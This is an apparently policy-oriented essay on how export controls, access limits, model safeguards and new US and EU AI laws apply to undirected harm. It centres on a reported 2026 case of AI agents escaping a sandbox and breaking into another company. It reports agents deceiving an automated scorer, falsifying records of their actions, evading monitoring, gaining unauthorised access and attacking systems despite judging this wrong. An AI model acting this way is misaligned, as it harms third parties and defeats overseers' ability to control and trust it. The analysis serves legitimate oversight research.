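| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
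| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The count covers only the computing power that restricted companies can use, at one data centre or at several linked ones. The links can be digital, so a customer cannot avoid the rule by splitting a job between two connected data centres. The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that each customer could have bought in a year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The government never enforced that rule, and the new one repeals it.

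### A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent 800 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. Their combined TPP is 12,665,600, which exceeds the threshold. If the data centre still has to buy the chips, its supplier needs a licence to ship them because Malaysia is one of the five listed countries, regardless of who the customers are or how few chips they rent. The supplier doesn't need this licence if the data centre belongs to an American company. Section 744.24 separately requires a licence if the supplier knows about the Chinese customer or BIS can presume that it does. If the chips are already installed, the data centre needs the licence. A data centre that was providing this much computing power to such companies before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

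The company's motives do not affect whether a licence is needed, even if it is training a model to forecast floods. The only use exempt from § 744.24 is a system that recommends products or content to shoppers and social media users, and a supplier relying on this exemption has to report it. Officials decide case by case whether to grant a licence, and they may consider the purpose. But the rule can block a transaction without proof that the buyer is malicious, and in that respect it depends less on a human bad actor than criminal law does.

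With 700 chips, the company would have 11,082,400 TPP, which is under the threshold. An older provision might still apply, because BIS now interprets it as covering any data centre that sells more than half its computing power to a restricted company. BIS says the provision has always meant this and wants past violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable.

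The company could also rent 400 chips from each of two unconnected data centres. Each would provide about 6.3 million TPP, and § 744.24 would apply to neither. The rule would apply if a Singaporean firm rented all 800 chips and trained the model on the company's behalf, because it covers computing power that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary.

### An American developer's agent in Texas

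Suppose an American developer tests its agents on 10,000 H100s in its own data centre in Texas, and some of the agents break into another company's systems. The chips total about 158 million TPP, 13 times the threshold.

| Condition in § 744.24 | Chinese company, 800 H100s in Malaysia | American developer, 10,000 H100s in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are going to, or already in, a data centre abroad | Yes | No |
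| The user or its parent has its headquarters in a restricted country | Yes | No |
| Such companies get more than 12 million TPP | Yes, about 12.7 million | No, they get none |
| The supplier knows this, or BIS can presume so | Yes, if it learns of the customer or gets no answer | There is nothing of the kind to know |
| Licence needed | Yes | No |

Harm that starts inside a developer meets none of the conditions for export controls. BIS states that all goods in the United States are subject to the export regulations in a general sense, but this only means the regulations would apply if someone exported the goods. National Law Review concludes that § 744.24 does not cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States, even by a Chinese company. The case for covering a developer's use of its own machines is weaker still.

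Moving the data centre abroad would change little. Sending the chips to Norway would be an export, but § 744.24 would not require a licence as long as no restricted company used them. In Malaysia, the developer could rely on the exception for American companies, and its supplier would send BIS the monthly reports. Officials would learn from these how many chips the developer had there, but not that its agents had been leaving notes for one another on a forbidden message board.

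Better evidence of the danger would not help either. A chip supplier might read OpenAI's account of the July attack and conclude that another escape was highly probable. Under export law, that belief would count as knowledge, but § 744.24 requires knowledge about which companies will use the chips.

If the agent copied its own model's weights to a server abroad, that would more clearly count as an export, because BIS has long treated sending software out of the country as one. The AI Diffusion Rule had put certain model weights on the control list, but Holland & Knight reports that the new rule removes that entry. An agent would probably not have applied for a licence, so the entry could not have directly stopped the copying, but it might have given the developer another reason to guard the weights.

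If the escaped copy then rented a machine with eight H100s, it would use about 1% of the threshold. It would also have no headquarters, so officials could apply the rule only to the person or company named on the account. The presumption about unanswered questions could help a little, because it gives a data centre that wants to keep buying American chips a reason to turn away customers whose owners it cannot identify, including an AI system renting in its own right.

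### Fewer developers, fewer escapes

Chip controls might still reduce undirected harm, such as an agent escaping from its developer, by limiting how many organisations can train a dangerous system. This works whether the developer would have been malicious, careless or unlucky, and it doesn't depend on identifying anyone after the event.

The threshold is low enough to slow the training of a model as expensive as GPT-4. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting 757 H100s for a year costs about $19.9 million. A restricted company that stayed just under the threshold would need two and a half years to spend the estimated $50 million it cost to train GPT-4. It could train smaller models much sooner and run agents on models that others had trained.

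Suppose, for illustration, that 12 developers can train the most capable models, and each has a 5% chance in any year of a serious escape. If chip controls kept four of them from training such models, the average number of escapes would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 a year. That one-third reduction would be worth having, and identity checks or criminal trials could not easily match it.

But the eight remaining developers would be as dangerous as before. Officials and news reports have named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the 2026 break-ins. All three are American, and export controls don't restrict their supply of chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register even protects that supply by requiring exporters to show that chip sales to China will not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. Chinese developers may have had escapes that nobody has disclosed, so these cases are weak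 evidence of which developers are most careless. Still, keeping chips from foreign rivals would not have prevented the best-documented cases.

The January rule also allows some sales of advanced chips to China if, among other conditions, the buyer checks its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. If officials can require a foreign buyer to screen its customers, they could also require it to isolate its tests and monitor its agents. Such conditions would still not reach the developer in Texas, because they are attached to a licence that it does not need.

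The new rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS issued the rule anyway. A court could treat BIS's earlier support as an admission that it lacked this power, and strike down part of the rule. The controls on shipping chips have a stronger legal basis, and most of the argument about limiting the number of developers would still hold.

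### Who may use the most capable models

Access restrictions apply to models that already exist. In spring 2026, developers gave models that could find serious software flaws only to selected organisations. Since then, they have also released models widely while withholding the most dangerous abilities from most users.

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic has released a single model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards.

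Two versions that share an underlying model have learned the same things in training but differ in what their safeguards allow. The developer decides who gets the weaker safeguards by judging the applicant, for example whether it is a real security company and whether its staff have a legitimate reason to write code that breaks into computers.

Limiting access this way makes sense for directed harm, because defenders get a version that helps them while criminals get one that refuses. It could have helped Hugging Face in July, when the filters on leading commercial models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack. Criminals can still steal a trusted user's access, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did.

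Giving only trusted users access to a dangerous ability can increase the danger when the harm is undirected. The developer has to relax, for those users, the safeguards that block the ability for everyone else, so there is less to stop the model if it does something its user never wanted. The user's honesty was the reason for relaxing the safeguards, but it doesn't protect against the model's own mistakes or aims. An honest security company could therefore have a more dangerous agent than a criminal using the public version, even though only the criminal intends harm.

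### When the developer is the user

A developer has at least as much access to its model as any user. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters in July, because otherwise it would partly have been measuring the filters instead of the model. Any developer that wants to know whether a model is dangerous has to do something similar, so a model may have the fewest restrictions at the stage when its developer knows least about it.

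Restricting the research model to a few employees kept outsiders away from it. But an access list limits the number of people who can use a model, and a few people can start many agents. None of the agents that joined the attack needed an employee's permission to join.

Dillingham's complaint about rules that take effect only on release also applies to access restrictions, because a developer could keep its most dangerous model from every customer and still have an accident with it. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model, so it would never have decided which customers could use it.

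Some internal limits would have been more useful than giving fewer employees access. OpenAI could have capped the number of agents running at once, or required a second team's approval before anyone resumed a test that had gone wrong. On 7 July, that team would have had to consider agents that had just gained administrator rights over an internal service and brought it down. These limits apply to what staff do with a model, and they make sense even if every employee is honest.

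### Safeguards that act on the model

Other safeguards apply to the model's behaviour. Developers reward models for refusing certain requests during training, so the tendency to refuse becomes part of the weights. They also run filters, separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks like an attack. Monitoring tools and sandboxes, both of which OpenAI used in July, also belong to this group.

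Filters and monitoring tools don't need to establish who the user is. A filter that blocks attempts to log in with a stolen password will do so whether the user is a thief, an honest customer or one of the developer's own researchers, as long as it is switched on. The same is true of a monitoring tool that detects an agent connecting to a stranger's server.

Some safeguards still have more trouble stopping harm that no human directs than harm that someone requests. A model can refuse a criminal's request to break into a company. But a harmless request, such as booking a Pilates class, gives it no reason to refuse at the start, so it has to reject a harmful step in its own plan several hours later. A filter that reads only requests would miss that step, so filters have to check the agent's actions as well.

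Safeguards had mixed results in 2026. OpenAI's normal filters blocked every attack in the ExploitGym trials, but Google's Gemini agents tried to hack Epoch AI's website with their safeguards on. Trained refusals did not stop OpenAI's agents, even though the agents had identified their attack as wrong. Trained refusals also failed with Anthropic's agents, apparently because the agents misidentified real companies as part of an exercise.

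| Safeguard | What it acts on | What happened in OpenAI's tests | Does it go with a stolen or escaped copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model's own choices | Agents called the attack unethical and joined it | Yes, unless someone retrains the model |
| Filters | Requests, answers and actions | OpenAI had switched them off | No |
| Monitoring | Records of what agents do | An alert on 27 June led to no halt; staff noticed the July escape after 11 days | No |
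| Sandbox | The computers an agent can reach | Agents got out through an unknown flaw | No |

Monitoring may be the easiest to improve, because a developer can use it during a test that requires the filters to be off. The test requires the agents to be free to attack the practice programs, but it doesn't require them to contact Hugging Face. A tool that automatically stopped a test at the first unexpected outside connection could have ended this one on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Such a tool would also stop some harmless tests, and researchers under pressure to finish might be tempted to turn it off.

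Monitoring and a sandbox can fail together, as the four legal instruments can. The ability that lets an agent escape the sandbox may also help it deceive the monitor, and some of OpenAI's agents had shown an interest in falsifying their own records.

Filters, monitoring and sandboxes depend on an operator to run them. A copy of a model on a rented machine that nobody controls would run without them. Of the safeguards in the table, it would keep only its trained refusals, which did not stop OpenAI's agents in July.

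## Do newer laws and proposals work without a human wrongdoer?

Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union no longer assume that a human must intend the harm. California's law on unsupervised AI models had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. New York had already adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Illinois adopted it on 7 July, the day before the escape. The European Union's code for the most advanced models also covers loss of control.

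The newer laws still rely on officials being able to find a company. They place duties on developers, mostly to write plans and file reports. Two other proposals deal with the AI agent itself. One would give it legal duties, and the other would give it an identity that strangers can check.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

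The law is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
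- acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A model that helps with a weapon is usually helping a person who wants one. Unsupervised conduct and evading control don't require a human wrongdoer, because the definition depends on whether anyone was supervising or controlling the model, not on anyone's intent.

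This leaves a gap for attacks that people do supervise. In the espionage campaign of 2025, people chose the targets and approved each escalation, which may well count as meaningful supervision. If so, a cyberattack run the same way would fall outside the definition no matter how many people it killed, unless the model also evaded control. Criminal law already covers such attacks, which makes the gap less serious.

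The comparison with human crimes is harder to apply. Murder requires a mental element as well as a death, so a court would have to decide whether to look for something like intent in the model or consider only its actions. The word "conduct" favours the second approach. This problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks, because the definition includes them without comparing them to a human crime.

The damage must also come from one incident. If agents carried out 500 unrelated break-ins that each cost the victim $4 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single break-in would come near the threshold. Most undirected harm so far has been on this smaller scale.

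### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal risk assessments every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These rules cover some of the internal testing that Dillingham complained almost no law was built to cover.

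The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation without proving that anyone intended harm. A large developer violates the law if it fails to publish its framework, report an incident or follow its framework. State of mind matters mainly for misleading statements, which the law excuses if the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. For the smallest of these large developers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

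Because the developer writes its own framework, it decides how much the state can enforce. If OpenAI had promised to halt any test whose agents reached the internet until a second team approved a restart, resuming on 7 July without that approval would have been a violation. If it had promised only to respond appropriately, the state would have had a much weaker case. The law therefore gives some force to a cautious company's promises, but gives every company a reason to promise less.

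### Would OpenAI have had to report the July attack?

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The State of California recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
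- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

No injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for applying the law. OpenAI's agents aimed to deceive an automated scorer, and in small trials some falsified records of their own actions. The law exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could still argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, or that the deception did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

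The best-documented escape of 2026 may therefore have created no duty to report under SB 53. OpenAI announced its part voluntarily, one day after discovering it, but a less open company might have read the definition narrowly and said nothing. Even when the duty applies, the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have shortened the 11 days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong.

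SB 53 might have helped more before the attack, when different people at OpenAI each knew some of the warning signs. A large developer must now give its safety staff an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger, and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It also cannot punish them for going to the attorney general. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, and an employee reading notes about missing files in May might not have seen a risk of 50 deaths.

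### New York's faster reports

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying a conclusion. But if different employees each know only some of the facts, officials may still have to argue about when the company as a whole knew enough.

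New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file their name, addresses, main owners and three contacts. They must renew the filing every two years. Hugging Face did not know for more than a week whose agents had attacked it. In a case like that, an official could use the filings to call every large developer in an afternoon and ask each to check its records, although the law does not require anyone to do this.

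The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims cannot sue under the law, but it does not change their other claims, including negligence. One clause preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for the harm. A developer could try to blame a customer, a software supplier, or even unforeseen behaviour by its own model, but a court could reject that argument.

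### Illinois' auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting 1 January 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment cannot depend on the result. It can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

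The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits begin. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, and the maximum penalties match New York's.

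A yearly audit would not catch agents that escape and break into another company within a week, but it could find the weaknesses that let them continue. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's controls in June might have asked why on-call staff could decide not to stop a test after an alert about agents with administrator rights. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and the law, which is easier to establish than whether its models are safe.

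### Europe's code

Europe comes closest to requiring prevention. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its drafters expected the safety obligations to apply to only about five to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

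A signatory identifies the risks of its model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. The state laws do not require this repetition. The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them and notify the EU's AI Office of its framework.

Signatories must complete the full process at least before putting a model on the market. During development, they also run lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as when a model has used a certain amount of computing power. OpenAI did not intend to release its research model, so the lighter evaluations are the most relevant part of the code, though they would have helped only if someone had acted on the results.

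BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A breach like the one at Hugging Face fits these categories much more easily than California's, because the EU categories don't require a death. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company not to report.

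Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, so carelessness is enough. The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for a large company is far more than the fines under the state laws. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

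| Rule | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Must the developer reduce an unacceptable risk? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | As its own framework provides | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | As its own framework provides | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | As its own framework provides | $1 million, then $3 million |
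| EU code and AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Two or five days for the incidents described above | Yes, then assess it again | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Officials have had little time to use these powers. New York's and Illinois' laws were not yet in force in December 2026. California sued OpenAI in November but brought both claims under laws other than SB 53, probably in part because the state wants an injunction and the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. SB 53 could still matter in that case, since courts let plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law rely on other statutes to prove that a business practice was unlawful.

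Europe may lack the staff to enforce its rules. When the code appeared in 2025, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay technical specialists much more. Without such specialists, officials would struggle to challenge a developer that declared its own risks acceptable.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also mentions loss of control, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Hawley's later bill with Chris Murphy would go beyond fines by making some failures to install safeguards a crime.

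### Law-following AI

All these laws try to change what a company does. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties on the AI agent too. They argue that developers should design agents that obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and that refuse illegal orders even from the people they work for. They consider this most urgent where the stakes are high, such as in government.

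Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into computer code, which works poorly for words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read a statute and reason about it in ordinary language. A developer could therefore train an agent to consider whether each step of its plan is lawful, much as a company expects its employees to do.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law can impose duties on an agent without giving it rights, so the proposal does not require treating the agent as a legal person. Personhood normally brings duties and also rights, such as the right to own property or to sue. They compare imposing duties on an agent with the invention of corporate personhood, when the law also began to address something other than a human being.

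A legal duty on agents would give developers a standard to train them to meet, and regulators a standard to test them against, even if nobody can fine or imprison an agent that breaks it. It would also fill the gap Weil found in vicarious liability, which does not cover agents because they have no legal duties to break. If agents had a duty not to enter other people's computers, a court could find that OpenAI's agents had broken it, and lawmakers could make OpenAI pay without proof that any employee was careless.

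The main objection is that training may not work. OpenAI's agents knew the rules they broke. An agent that tries to obey the law can also break it if it is wrong about the facts, as Anthropic's agents apparently were.

The law can also be unclear, as Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's browser agent shows. A law-following agent in that case would have had to guess whether it was allowed to log in. If it refused whenever lawyers disagreed, it would often be useless. Laws also conflict between countries, and some countries have laws that few people elsewhere would want an agent to enforce.

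Some harmful acts are lawful or nearly so. Cancelling a stranger's place in a Pilates class may break the gym's terms without being a crime, so an agent trained to obey only core criminal law might still do it. Developers would also have a reason to suspend such training for hacking tests, just as OpenAI switched off its filters.

### Identifiers and registries

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, so that other people can find out about that particular agent as well as the model behind it. Aviation already does something similar. Each Boeing 747 has its own registration mark, and an engineer can learn from its type what it has in common with other 747s.

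An identifier could include who runs the agent, whom to contact if it malfunctions, and whether it has passed a safety check. This resembles a know-your-customer check, except that anyone dealing with the agent could use it, not only the company that rents out the computers. If the agents at Hugging Face had carried identifiers, the company could have contacted OpenAI on 11 July instead of working out the connection with it nine days later. OpenAI could then have stopped the agents two days before Hugging Face cut them off.

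If the agent has to present the identifier itself, a misbehaving agent might not do so. One that uses decoys and stolen passwords can leave it out. An operator could instead attach the identifier to all traffic leaving its network, where the agent cannot interfere. That would not have worked in July either, because the agents got out by a route OpenAI did not know about.

*How to Count AIs* and *Law at the Speed of AI* recommend that websites refuse any agent without an identifier. To do this, a website must first recognise that its visitor is an agent, which can be hard when the agent imitates a person's browser. The website might then require every visitor to prove they are human, which would take up ordinary people's time and reduce their privacy. A central registry would also record who uses which agents, and both thieves and governments would want that information.

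Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act could make identifiers more important. If Congress required large platforms to admit agents on equal terms, as the bill's full name suggests it would, those platforms would need a reliable way to tell an authorised agent from an impostor. They might also find it harder to turn away an agent just because they distrusted it.

### When no operator is left

California's definition includes the most difficult case, a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but the duties fall on the developer. Those duties may lead the developer to guard its models better before an escape, since its framework has to describe how it protects unreleased weights. After an escape, the developer can report what happened and pay a fine, but neither would stop the escaped copy, nor would a European order to withdraw the model from the market.

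The three state laws do less if the copy came from a smaller company. None of them covers a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, even if it can keep itself running. A developer whose model is above that threshold but whose revenue is below $500 million has to report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

Law-following AI has an advantage here because an escaped copy keeps its training. If that training still stopped the copy from stealing passwords or committing fraud, it would have a harder time paying for its computers. But a copy that escaped against its developer's wishes would already have violated one important restriction, so the remaining restrictions would be poor protection.

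An agent's identifier can help even when the agent no longer has an operator, if the identifier expires. Suppose the firm whose agent chased unpaid invoices had to renew the agent's registration every three months. After the firm closed, nobody would renew it, and banks and e-mail services that checked the registry would stop dealing with the agent. Nobody would have to find the firm's former owners or decide whether they had done anything wrong. This works only where businesses check the registry, and it would not affect an agent using someone else's account.

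The remaining option is emergency response, which means finding the machines running the system, disconnecting them and replacing any stolen credentials, preferably before the system copies itself elsewhere. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that governments have no common framework for analysing and responding to such incidents, and that experts disagree on the best warning signs. California and Illinois do send incident reports to their emergency agencies, but neither state's law lets the agency order a cloud company to switch off a machine.
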